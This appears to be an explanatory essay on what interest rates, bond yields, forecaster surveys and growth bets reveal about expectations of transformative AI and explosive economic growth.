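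Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that financial markets already contain a forecast. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, according to which prices reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should push up real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. In a simple version of the standard equation,

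real interest rate = impatience + growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

If impatience is 1% and expected growth is 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone were sure of 30% growth, it would be 31%. Long-term real rates were far below that, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, whether it turned out well or badly.

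The expected effect is much smaller if investors are unsure. Suppose they think an explosion or a catastrophe might make a bond's payout almost worthless to them before it arrives. By the same equation, a 20% chance of this within 30 years would add only about 0.7 percentage points to the yearly return on a 30-year bond, and a 50% chance would add 2.3. A 50% chance within ten years would add 6.9 points to the yearly return on a ten-year bond. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think an explosion is likely soon, but weak evidence that they have ruled one out.

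Critics doubt that investors have thought about the question at all. Experience pricing ordinary companies may not help much with an unprecedented event, and an investor who sees the mistake could lose money for years before others agree. The equation also depends on the gains reaching the people who buy bonds. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down. Rates can also rise for other reasons, such as government borrowing or a boom in building data centres.

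In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. If investors had taken the releases as signs of an approaching intelligence explosion, yields should have risen.

### What forecasters expect

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, whether AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it grew tenfold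 a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. Evidence that AI could do this would therefore remove most of the disagreement, but both groups would still consider a threefold acceleration unlikely. The experts thought it more likely than not only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

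The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. For every extreme event in the survey, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the median superforecaster gave a probability below 0.5% and the median expert gave one above 18%. A gap remained even under the assumption of a threefold acceleration. METR considers the results only suggestive because so few people took part.

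A larger survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found the same divide over consequences. It asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public about the US economy. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, slightly above official forecasts.

The survey also included a rapid scenario for 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and AI researchers finish years of work in months or days. Under that scenario, experts expected growth of only around 4% a year, and the median economist expected 3.5%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, gives the economists' 80% interval for 2050 as 1% to 7%. Respondents mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population and the years it takes to build power plants. The scenario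 described what AI could do, so forecasters could assume that rules or habits would limit its use.

Even the top of the economists' range, 3.5% a year, is far below explosive growth. At that rate, output doubles in 20 years. Bayesian Investor, who took part as a superforecaster, predicted 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would multiply output about 260-fold.

Karger and colleagues found that long-run forecasts differed mainly because people disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. So proof that AI research was accelerating might change few minds about GDP.

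### Bets on growth

A public bet makes people say in advance what would count as being wrong, but they have to agree on a threshold. Christiano once proposed 10% growth in world output in a single year. Another writer, who put the chance of an intelligence explosion with growth well above 10% at about 60%, offered to bet that US output would grow by more than 10% in at least one of the next fifteen years. A critic replied that this bet was far too timid for someone who thought AI might soon transform the world.

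A single year is also a poor test because growth can be high after a recession. An economy that shrinks by 10% and then recovers completely grows by 11% in the second year, although it is no larger than before the recession. Bettors can avoid this problem by counting only growth above the previous peak, or by using an average over ten years. Growth of more than 10% in a year can also happen without AI, as it last did in the US during the Second World War.

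The level of the threshold matters as much as the period. If the threshold were 30% a year, someone who expected Patel's 20% would lose the bet even if growth rose tenfold to that rate. If it were 5%, an ordinary boom could come close to reaching it. An average of 10% over ten years would be strong evidence against steady growth, but people who expected an explosion and people who expected an accelerating trend could both claim to have been right.

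GDP might become a poor measure by then. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey doubted that US GDP would still mean much in a radically changed world, and were unsure whether it would include industry in space.

Someone who bets on an explosion may also gain little from winning. After an explosion, they might be so rich that the money hardly mattered, and after a catastrophe there would be nobody to pay. The person who doubts an explosion can solve this by paying at the start and getting the money back with interest if growth stays normal. The bet is then a loan, and the interest rate the borrower accepts indicates how likely they really think an explosion is.
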